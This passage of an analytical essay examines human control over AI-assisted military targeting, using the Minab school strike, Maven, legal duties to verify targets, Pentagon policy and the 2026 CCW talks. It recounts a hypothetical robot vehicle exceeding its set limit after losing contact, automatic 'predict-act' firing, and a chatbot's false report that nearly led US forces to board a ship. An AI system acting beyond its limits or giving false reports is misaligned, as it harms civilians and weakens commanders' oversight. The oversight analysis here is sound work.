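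Different people and organizations handle different parts of a targeting network. In the Minab case, an intelligence agency kept the database, an analyst wrote a note in another system, a company supplied the software and a military command approved the strike. Each could accurately describe its own part without explaining how a school became a target. Palantir, for example, may be right that it was not responsible for the data, but the officers who used Maven believed it would catch bad data.

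Ling asks whether the person who approves a target will know or care how old the data behind it are, whether anyone else must also approve it, and whether the training data include examples of what not to attack. Investigators would need answers to the same questions, but companies and governments may keep the software secret, and some models are too complex for anyone to fully trace how they produce their outputs.

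She is partly contrasting a simple task with a difficult one. No log could reduce the status of a building in a city to a single radio signal. But an investigator can learn which image a model received, what it recommended and what the officer did next without understanding every calculation inside the model.

### What a usable record would hold

A record of a strike should let someone who was not there follow the case from the first piece of data to the final assessment. The table lists what the record would need to contain and the questions about Minab that a reader could answer from each item.

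| What to keep | Question about Minab |
|---|---|
| Every source behind the target, with its date and any warnings | How old was the newest image, and who waived the warning? |
| The version and settings of each program | What could Maven check on that day? |
| What each program recommended, including scores and alternatives | Why did the site become a first-day target? |
| What each person had on screen and which files they opened | Did anyone look at an image of the playground? |
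| When each person opened and closed the case | Was there time for a real check? |
| Every change, objection, override and approval, with a name | Did anybody question the target, and who answered? |
| Damage assessments, reports of civilian harm and later corrections | Did staff correct the entry and look for others like it? |

All the organisations involved would have to use the same case number and synchronise their clocks so that investigators could tell whether a warning arrived before or after an approval. Investigators would also need a copy of the record that the command under investigation could not alter.

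A language model can answer the same question differently the next day, so the record should contain the exact question, the documents the model received, its full answer and the model's version. When a supplier replaces a model, somebody has to keep the old one so investigators can run it again.

The record should also include near misses. Torpey describes a recent case in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst false information that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. Such cases reveal faults before anyone dies from them, but only if people report them.

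A detailed record can show that an officer kept a file open for 20 minutes, but not that the officer read it. Staff who know that supervisors count the minutes may leave files open without reading them. The record can also make a careless process look orderly, which is close to Ben Daniel's complaint about the approvals in Gaza. Investigators would therefore need to compare the record with interviews and evidence from the strike site.

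### The people who examine the harm

Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people across the armed forces. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

A larger team would have faced the same pressure and used the same databases, so it might still have missed the school. But its job would have been to look for civilians, while everyone else was trying to complete a list of targets.

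The public also receives less information. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025. By 3 December 2026, the command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year. Researchers repeating Shabibi's analysis for the current version of Maven will have no official casualty estimates to compare with reports from the ground.

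If Central Command's one remaining specialist spent a working day on each of the 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days of the war, the review would take about 50 years. At that pace, a team of ten could review a random sample of 300 strikes in six weeks. If 5 per cent of the sample had hit the wrong target, the rate for all 13,000 would probably be between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent, or roughly 300 to 1,000 strikes. The team could produce this estimate during the war, and it would help a commander decide whether to slow down.

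## Forms of human control and what each requires

People who agree that humans must control targeting often mean different kinds of control. A commander exercises control by slowing down a campaign, an officer by refusing a single target, and engineers by limiting where a weapon can fly, perhaps years before anyone uses it.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

An early statement of the term appears in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), in which the British campaign group answered its own government. The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the strength of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be legal. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that somebody sets the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon, so the promise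 meant little until the government said what control involved. The group proposed three requirements:

- **Information:** The operator and the planners know the target area, why someone or something suggested this target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do there.
- **Action:** A person has to do something to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

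All three apply to each attack. One attack may include several objects, but the group believes control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

The information requirement covers decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons. An officer who approves a strike on a truck because the screen labels it "launcher" has acted and can be held to account, but does not know why the program selected the truck. Article 36 (2015) said that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

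Others soon dropped the words "over individual attacks" from the phrase. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shorter phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A commander may have different amounts of control at each of these levels, such as full control over whether to use Maven but very little over the 700th strike of the day.

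DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, sets out four later definitions. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, asked for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a quick way to call off the attack. In 2015 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for a Washington think tank, asked for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. DiNapoli lists Article 36's elements from 2016 as predictable technology, accurate information, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. The group's *Human control and autonomous weapons* (2016) introduced a briefing paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes. In 2017 the Red Cross added limits on the weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, operating time and movement.

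Only Horowitz and Scharre leave out the ability to intervene once an attack has begun. They have a point, because a gun crew cannot recall a shell and few people would say that artillery is therefore out of control. But the ability to stop an attack matters more the longer the gap between the last human decision and the explosion, because more can change in that time. A shell lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for an hour.

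### Tracking and tracing

By 2018 the phrase "meaningful human control" was popular, but engineers could not tell from it what to build. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to fill that gap with a theory from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have causes, as long as their own way of deciding responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child has this kind of control, but would lose it during a seizure, even with a foot still on the pedal.

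Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to people who act through machines. They propose two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** People can always trace what the system did to at least one human in its design or use. On the full theory, that person understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

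If the officials' accounts are right, tracking failed in the case of the school at Minab. US policy gave everyone involved a reason not to attack a school, and the walls and playground markings were visible from space, but the target list reflected neither. Tracing is uncertain because, although many people handled the file, it isn't clear that any of them understood both how the site had entered the list and what Maven would and would not check.

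Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A defensive gun that fires only at incoming shells could meet both, and a system could fail both even if a tired officer approves every attack. The theory is therefore a better guide than the labels "in," "on" and "out of the loop." But it has no rule for whose reasons count when a commander wants speed and a military lawyer wants another review, and no measure of how well a system has to track those reasons.

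The tracing condition requires more than finding someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Punishing a person who lacked these would be unfair, and a court might refuse.

### Five forms compared

The table compares five forms of control by what they give the person who is supposed to have it.

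| Form | What the person knows | Time available | What they can change | If the link fails | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | The evidence on one target | Seconds to days | Approve, refuse or ask for more | No new attacks, but earlier approvals may stand | The officer who approved |
| Supervision with a veto | What the weapon reports on its way | Whatever remains before impact | Stop or redirect the attack | The attack goes on, unless silence means stop | The supervisor |
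| Limits set beforehand | The area and the expected targets, not the particular case | Hours to months | Area, duration, target types and number | The limits still apply | Whoever set the limits, and the engineers who made them work |
| Control across the targeting process | Each person knows one part | Varies by step | Their own step | Depends on who loses contact | Several people, each for a part |
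| Command by intent or directive | The purpose, and how the system behaved in tests | Days to months | The aim, the priorities and when the system must report | The system applies its instructions alone | The commander who delegated |

A force can combine these forms of control. It might limit the area where a weapon can operate, approve each target inside that area, and let a supervisor stop the weapon on its way to the target. Each form covers some of the others' weaknesses, provided they do not all depend on the same map or data link.

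The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof examined meaningful human control in military operations in a 2019 article. DiNapoli draws on Ekelhof's work for the view that military decisions are spread across many people and machines. The strike on the truck fits this view, because analysts, lawyers, a commander and a rocket crew each controlled part of it. A definition of human control that covers only the person who fires the weapon would leave out most of what they did.

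It would also leave out the people who built the system. DiNapoli describes the collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with a tanker near Singapore in August 2017, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, other stations could take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station had control. None of the people who developed or introduced the system is known to have faced any consequences.

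The danger of spreading control is that everyone may do their part well while nobody is in charge of the result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test, although it is not about war. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: the power to change the goals later; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with disturbances; and subordinate goals that fit the main one. In a targeting process, an analyst with a daily quota of nominations and a lawyer trying to prevent unlawful strikes may have goals that do not fit, and adding more people would not solve that.

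### Meaningful human command

Some military researchers think control is the wrong aim. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues argue that direct human control "negates" the speed that makes AI useful in a contest of decision cycles. Direct control also needs a steady data link, which an enemy will try to jam. They also argue that it does not match how armies work, because commanders already give subordinates a purpose and leave the method to them. This practice, called mission command, goes back to the Prussian army and resembles what Boyd recommended in 1987.

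Under meaningful human command, a machine would receive the commander's intent (the purpose, the limits and the desired result) and decide how to carry it out. The commander would keep authority and responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea that autonomy leaves a gap in accountability, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of the machine.

Their main example is an imaginary robot vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks the middle one, which has some cover. The vehicle's orders are to put staying hidden ahead of speed, and to send a recommendation if any detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust on the track slows the vehicle and adds 2 or 3 per cent, so it continues. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects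 that it has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour later.

The vehicle probably did the right thing. Exceeding the limit by two percentage points mattered little, whereas a wounded soldier gets worse while the vehicle waits and might have died if it had stopped. In a strike, however, continuing without an answer may kill somebody, and later approval cannot undo that. A rule that lets a machine relax its limits when it loses contact may therefore suit an ambulance, but it would be dangerous in an armed drone.

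The argument also relies too much on the story. An earlier study for the Association of the United States Army rated shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change these four ratings to "yes", two of them with qualifications, based on how their fictional vehicle behaves. They agree with the earlier study that mutual trust does not apply, because a machine cannot trust a commander. They also say realistic training and much better communication between people and machines must come first.

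DiNapoli disagrees with them about what control means. He thinks a person's control of a system is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". A person can do this without steering, as when a father walking in the park controls his four-year-old by telling her to stay on the path, and takes her hand when they reach the road. On this definition, command through intent is a form of control, provided that the commander understands what the machine will do with the order. This framing is better than choosing between command and control because it keeps attention on whether the commander understands.

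### Directives written in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) had introduced that phrase three years earlier, with a different method. Some machines act too fast for people to follow, and others do so little for so long that people stop paying attention. Devitt suggests making the human decision in advance, when people can think it through. The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves.

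An advance control directive would describe what the machine can do, the missions and conditions it covers, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for each function, and what records the machine must keep. Before signing, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. In the simulations, they would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until people could follow each choice. A commander who received only part of the relevant information could not take full responsibility for the directive, just as a patient misled by doctors cannot give valid consent.

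Devitt acknowledges the weakness of the medical model. After more than 40 years, there is considerable evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and few planning conversations cover what actually happens. Devitt thinks machines may be easier to plan for because engineers can restrict them to a few functions, and a machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

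The second of these advantages is also a weakness, because a machine that never departs from its instructions follows them even when they no longer fit. A more important difference in targeting is that a patient signs a directive about their own body, while a commander signs one about other people's lives. Devitt points out that commanders still risk legal blame and moral injury, but the people near the target bear a risk they never accepted.

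Devitt's less controversial examples are rescue robots in a collapsed mine, torpedoes sent to disable a ship and automatic defence against cyberattacks. In the chapter, Devitt says that a force that considers an autonomous weapon justified should have to write down why and within what limits, but does not endorse any particular weapon. This is a sound minimum requirement because a written directive would show investigators what the commander expected, and when.

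### When a prediction triggers the attack

An officer who writes a directive has to give the machine a test for when to act, such as a confidence score. White (2026), deputy director of the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, argued in the college's online journal in November that the OODA loop is turning into a straight line. Software first merges observing and orienting into recognition, then begins to anticipate what will happen. In the last stage, which White calls "predict-act", the system acts automatically once its prediction passes a preset level of confidence, so the human decision moves to setting that level.

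White cites Aegis, the Phalanx ship-defence gun and Israel's Iron Dome as systems that already work this way, along with Ukrainian drones that finish an attack by themselves when jammed. But calculating where a missile will be in two seconds is a physics problem, and success at it is no evidence that a system can reliably classify a truck as a launcher.

The article is a warning rather than a proposal. An enemy could feed false signals to the sensors and provoke a predictable attack. Two automated forces could also set each other off, as trading programs did on 6 May 2010, when they briefly wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the US stock market. White wants systems to default to restraint when uncertain. Commanders would demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept less in fast defensive fighting. They would also assign teams to try to deceive their own software, and require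 staff to reconstruct the reasoning behind randomly chosen plans.

These safeguards are sensible, but a confidence threshold is only as reliable as the score it is applied to. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies cardboard wheels as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent may not help, because a good decoy can also score 99 per cent.

As with the lists of flagged people, how often a confidence score is right depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose a score of 95 per cent is right 95 per cent of the time where half the trucks are launchers. In a city where only one truck in 100 is a launcher, the screen would still show 95, but the score would be right only about 16 per cent of the time, if launchers and ordinary trucks each received it at the same rates as before. A reader who replied to White's article made a similar point, that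 a confidence score reflects the labels and assumptions of people who worked on the model long before.

White's predict-act system also has no step in which anyone asks about things the score does not measure, such as who is standing next to a truck that the system predicts is a launcher.

### Who decides about the actual attack?

Critics of advance and distributed control say that everyone involved may have made a decision without anyone deciding to attack these particular people at this particular moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two sides in the dispute. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that a force can keep meaningful control by following NATO's targeting procedures, if it plans properly and chooses suitable weapons. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro replied that a human operator must always make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Article 36 agrees with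 them and asks that people deliberate on the legal and moral questions each time. The Red Cross, according to DiNapoli, more tentatively doubts whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks targets.

DiNapoli argues that people can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators and as supervisors, and that less control in one role requires more in another. The US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can fire without a human deciding each time. In his view it can still be under human control, because engineers worked out beforehand what counts as a threat. He also rejects the argument that people cannot control a machine whose data they have no time to check, comparing them to a conductor, who directs an orchestra without playing every instrument.

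The comparison between a commander and a conductor is limited because a conductor hears a wrong note at once, whereas a commander may wait months to learn that a strike hit the wrong building. Counter-rocket, artillery, and mortar (C-RAM) defense is a better example, but it works because a mortar round in flight is easy to define and carries no people.

DiNapoli also uses a hypothetical in which a drone sent to kill a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat kills a civilian instead. If many men in the area matched the description, the commander is mainly responsible. If the drone mistook yellow for blue, the designers and testers may be. If it could not tell the colours apart and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be. This assigns blame clearly, but the critics are concerned with what happens before the missile is fired, and none of these people was in a position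 to notice that the man was the wrong target.

Another of his examples supports the critics. An autonomous drone follows a group of fighters from a crowded street into a quieter one and fires, killing several civilians. He supposes that the strike is lawful, but one block further on, the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians, and a person might have waited. Engineers could program a drone to compare firing now with firing in a minute, but they could not list every such opportunity in advance, and this drone's designers had never seen that street.

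The critics' argument also has a weakness, because a decision made close to the moment of attack can be badly informed, as it was on the *Vincennes*. The experiments on deference suggest that people with little evidence of their own tend to follow the machine. Planners who have studied a building for a month usually know far more about it than an officer with two minutes, but they cannot know what changed on the morning of the attack. A check shortly before the attack is most valuable when the officer looks for changes since the planning, which is a much smaller task than judging the whole case again.

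### A vehicle stops beside a school

Suppose a program identifies a pickup truck as a rocket launcher and nominates it as a target at 10:00, while the truck is driving along an empty road. An armed drone will be ready to attack at 10:10. At 10:06 the truck stops beside a school. The data link is failing, and each message now takes 90 seconds to arrive.

**When an officer must approve each strike,** the officer looks at the latest picture at 10:05 and approves. The picture was taken at 10:03:30 and shows the empty road. The approval reaches the drone at 10:06:30, when the truck is already at the school. If the officer approved "this truck", the drone can attack at 10:10 with valid human approval, even though the situation has changed since the picture was taken.

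If the officer approved "this truck, on this stretch of road, before 10:12", the approval lapses once the truck leaves the road. The drone can check a position and a clock without any link, and it doesn't have to recognise a school. It requests a new approval, receives no reply and does not fire. This protects the children, but the truck may later launch its rockets at somebody else.

**Under supervision with a veto,** the drone will attack at 10:10 unless somebody stops it. With a delay of 90 seconds each way, the picture of the truck beside the school arrives at 10:07:30. If the supervisor takes 30 seconds to react, the order to stop reaches the drone at 10:09:30, 30 seconds before the attack. If the delay grows to two minutes each way, the picture arrives at 10:08 and the order at 10:10:30, after the attack.

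A veto works only if the time left before the attack is longer than twice the delay plus the time the supervisor needs. Here four minutes are left when the truck stops. A veto takes three and a half minutes if the delay is 90 seconds, which is in time, but four and a half if the delay is two minutes, which is too late. If the link fails completely, the supervisor cannot veto the attack, although the force's procedures may still describe a human on the loop.

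Engineers can reverse the rule so that the drone attacks only if it has recently received a message to continue. The supervisor would have to look at a new picture before sending each message, because an automatic signal would show only that the radio was working. An enemy could then stop attacks by jamming the link, and Hepworth and colleagues would rightly object that this gives the enemy a weapon. In this case, however, jamming would delay an attack, whereas under the opposite rule it might lead to an attack on a school.

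**Under limits set beforehand,** the drone may attack one launcher in a marked area before noon, but not within 300 metres of any school on its map. The truck is too close to the school, so the drone holds its fire whether or not it has a link. This is the best of the three results if the school is on the map. At Minab, the databases still listed a school's site as military, so a limit based on them would have allowed the attack.

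A list of permitted places is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If staff leave a school off the forbidden list, a drone can attack beside it, but if they allow attacks only on roads they have checked that morning, a forgotten school is outside the permitted area. A list of permitted places takes longer to prepare and lets more enemy launchers escape. An enemy who works out the rule may also park launchers beside schools deliberately.

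Command through intent gives a less certain result. With the order "Stop the launcher and protect civilians", the drone has to balance two goals, and the outcome depends on how engineers turned the order into numbers. A system that fires when its confidence passes a threshold does worst, because the score measures only whether the truck is a launcher, not whether civilians are nearby. If the score was 97 per cent on the empty road, it is still 97 per cent when the truck is beside the school.

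If the drone in this example has fuel for another 40 minutes, it can also wait, following the truck until it leaves or the link recovers. A ship's crew with 30 seconds before a missile hits cannot wait, so the default there should be to fire at the missile. The right default when contact fails depends on who would be harmed by waiting or by acting.

### What scale changes

Approving strikes one by one takes more work as their number grows, but writing limits that cover many strikes takes hardly any more. If a team spends 40 hours on a directive that covers 1,000 attacks, it has spent an average of 2.4 minutes on each. That may be plenty for 1,000 incoming shells, because the same reasoning applies to all of them, but it is very little for 1,000 buildings.

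A mistake in a directive can affect every strike under it, whereas a wrong approval normally affects only one. A commander who relies on advance limits should therefore cap the number of attacks. With a cap of 20, somebody has to look at the results before the machine can carry out a 21st attack. The commander can also change the goal at that point, an ability that Chin and colleagues treat as part of control.

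Some decisions need a person's judgement each time. They include decisions to attack people whom software has identified from their behaviour or contacts, buildings that civilians may be using, and any target that has moved or changed its use since someone approved it. The relevant facts in these cases are hard to specify in advance, and a mistake is likely to kill somebody who should have been safe.

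People can set limits in advance for defence against missiles and shells, where the target is easy to define and waiting is deadly. They may also be able to do this for attacks on warships far from other traffic, for a short period and in an area that staff have recently checked. Systems can also make most choices that harm nobody directly, such as where to point a camera or which weapons to suggest, within set limits. These choices still need occasional review, because an officer may later form a belief based on what the camera missed.

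Targeting should pause for review when the link fails, when the newest picture is older than an agreed age, when two sources disagree, or when target nominations arrive faster than staff can read them. A commander under pressure will be tempted to waive the pause each time, so it should start automatically. Any analyst should also be able to start one, but only a named officer who has seen the reason for it should be able to end it.

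## What law and policy require of human control

The law of armed conflict has no general rule that a person must approve each strike. It places duties on people and states, and it governs attacks whatever equipment is used to plan or carry them out. Whether it requires a pause before a strike depends mostly on a rule about checking targets.

### Distinction, proportionality and verification

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept distinction and proportionality as customary law, which develops from what states generally do and regard as obligatory.

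Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim at fighters and military objectives but not at civilians or civilian objects. A truck or a building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A barracks that has become a school no longer qualifies, even if a database still lists it as a barracks. Attackers in doubt about a house or a school must presume that it is civilian.

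Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Commanders may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in the houses beside the truck, but someone still has to judge how much harm destroying one launcher would justify.

Article 57 of the protocol sets out steps for applying these principles. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. The force must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military.

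Britain raised Article 57 again at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that ended in Geneva on 4 September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate argued that people make the legal judgements about expected effects and military advantage, and armed forces carry out those judgements through measures of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

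On either view, an officer can comply without steering a missile or watching it fly, but must know enough about the particular attack to anticipate its effects.

### Who plans or decides?

In the strike on the truck, the analyst, the lawyer, the commander and the rocket crew each knew only some of the facts. A narrow reading of "plan or decide" covers only the commander and the senior planners. Switzerland once declared that these duties applied only to officers at battalion level and above, but later withdrew the declaration. A broader reading also includes analysts whose work largely determines which targets reach the commander.

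An American bombing in 1999 shows how responsibility can disappear between organisations. During NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the CIA proposed an attack on a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade but got the building's location wrong, and an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy, killing three people. Databases that should have revealed the mistake listed the embassy at an old address. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal concluded that the aircrew were not to blame, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information.

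The United States still paid compensation, since a state can owe reparation even when no individual has committed a crime. The committee also wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. This standard is more useful for a network because it covers how commanders organise the work as well as what they knew about one building.

The duty to cancel raises a similar problem. Britain understands it to bind only people who have the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. This is fair to an analyst who doubts the label but cannot stop the strike. However, a force could then reduce the number of people bound by the duty by giving fewer people the power to stop an attack. Commanders can avoid that result by treating a working channel for reporting doubts as part of their own duty to verify.

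Article 57 probably does not apply to engineers who trained a vision model a year before it was used in an attack, because they were not planning any particular attack. The state remains responsible for how it uses the model.

### Can a force make verification infeasible by hurrying?

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Authentication is only part of verification, since an analyst with a genuine but ten-year-old photograph of a military compound would still need to find out what is there today.

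Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes. If a launcher will drive away in 20, the enemy has made the full check infeasible, and the commander must decide on whatever evidence the staff can get in time. Buildings don't move, so a force with 1,000 of them on its list and enough reviewers to check 160 a day can check them all in a week. If the commander attacks all 1,000 on the first day, 840 go unchecked because of the schedule the commander chose.

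A commander could defend that schedule. Military considerations count towards feasibility, and a week's delay might let the enemy move its headquarters out of those buildings. The committee on Yugoslavia accepted that commanders need some discretion over which resources to use and how. Courts and investigators also judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

A stricter reading applies the duty to the schedule as well. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and the people who plan an attack usually set its pace. On this reading, a commander who claims there was no time to check must show a military reason for the deadline for each building, or at least each group of buildings. This reading fits the treaty better, since "everything feasible" would mean very little if a commander could reduce what was feasible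 by setting a higher daily quota. It would also apply to commanders who waive a warning about old data to save time, as senior commanders allegedly did before the strike on Minab.

Faster software can make the legal duty more demanding. If a program can find a recent image of every building in a few minutes, it is harder for a force to argue that checking the images was infeasible.

### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

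The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum time or amount of evidence, and it does not require a person in the loop for every attack. The appropriate level may differ between a ship defending itself from missiles and a drone searching a city.

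The directive's strength is its review procedure. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before a force can use it. They consider matters such as testing, safeguards and legal compliance, but the deputy defence secretary can waive their review in urgent cases. Human-supervised defences that protect ships or bases from sudden attacks are exempt from the review.

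Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. The 2023 text defines them as weapons that attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A weapon remains semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets, alerts the operator to them and ranks the selected ones, provided the operator still decides which targets to select. These weapons must still be tested, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls.

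The directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a planning tool that recommends targets to a headquarters can fall outside it. The boundary is awkward, however, because the Air Force classes even the Distributed Common Ground System as a weapon system.

The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 do cover such tools. They require personnel to use appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for AI, whether or not it is in a weapon. But they do not require the directive's two rounds of senior approval.

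Congress has mostly followed the directive's categories. Its defence act for 2024 requires the defence secretary to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The act for 2025 also requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires the Pentagon to report how long officers spend on targets that software has nominated.

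### What Anthropic's terms covered

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involved the same distinction between weapons and advice. The company's chief executive argued that the best AI models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's restriction on weapons did not bar Claude's work in Maven, where a person makes the final decision. Even if the company had won every point about autonomous weapons, the approving officer might have had no more time or photographs to base that decision on.

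The Pentagon reasonably objected to letting a supplier decide how a government may fight, since voters can't remove the supplier. But a company may know more than its customer about how often its model fails, and a standard of "any lawful purpose" doesn't answer the hard questions about verification. A contract is also a weak safeguard when the customer can switch suppliers.

### The text agreed in Geneva

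Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument. The elements are not law, and the governments did not decide whether the instrument should be binding.

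In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the definition in paragraph 25 of the group's report. The definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

The draft on the table at the start of the last week contained fairly specific requirements for human control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists them:

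- A responsible chain of command would oversee the system, so that a person could assess whether its use was lawful.
- The force would limit the types of target, the scale, time and area of the operation, and the number of engagements.
- Only a person could change the targets or the mission's limits.
- People would be able to deactivate or neutralise the system.

The draft also called for adequate predictability and reliability, traceability, explainability, and testing in realistic and varied conditions, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It considers the risk of a mistake much lower with a tank than with an ordinary bus, which may carry soldiers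 in the morning and only civilians by the afternoon.

#### The argument over two words

Delegates spent much of the final week debating whether to write "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate said that pairing the words in the older order encourages people to read the phrase as meaning continuous human control over the system. People could instead exercise judgement through the system's design, the limits of its mission and the decision to activate it. Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement throughout an operation, because nobody could usefully intervene in an air defence system when only seconds are available.

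Bangladesh worried that a reference to "indirect" control could make human involvement remote or merely procedural. Canada viewed the proposed measures as dependent on the situation, not as obligations that all apply together, while the ICRC said all of them were necessary and already expressed in general terms.

The United States rejected the phrase "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. U.S. representatives argued that existing law does not require fixed standards of control and that such standards could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons.

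The September text uses the phrase "control and human judgment". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the text requires both to ensure compliance with the law and includes measures for exercising them. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

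The agreed wording also hides differences over what it requires of states. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. Russia said states should choose their own forms of control. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China also commits rhetorically to human control while leaving ample room for interpretation.

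### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members then had to decide what to do with the text. Before their Review Conference, Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed 15 days of negotiations a year for the next two years and a "draft protocol" by 2028. A group of seven countries had wanted 25 days and a finished draft in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

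The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that it instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will wait until the instrument is drafted to decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. They and most other participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers the technology. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block a treaty mandate.

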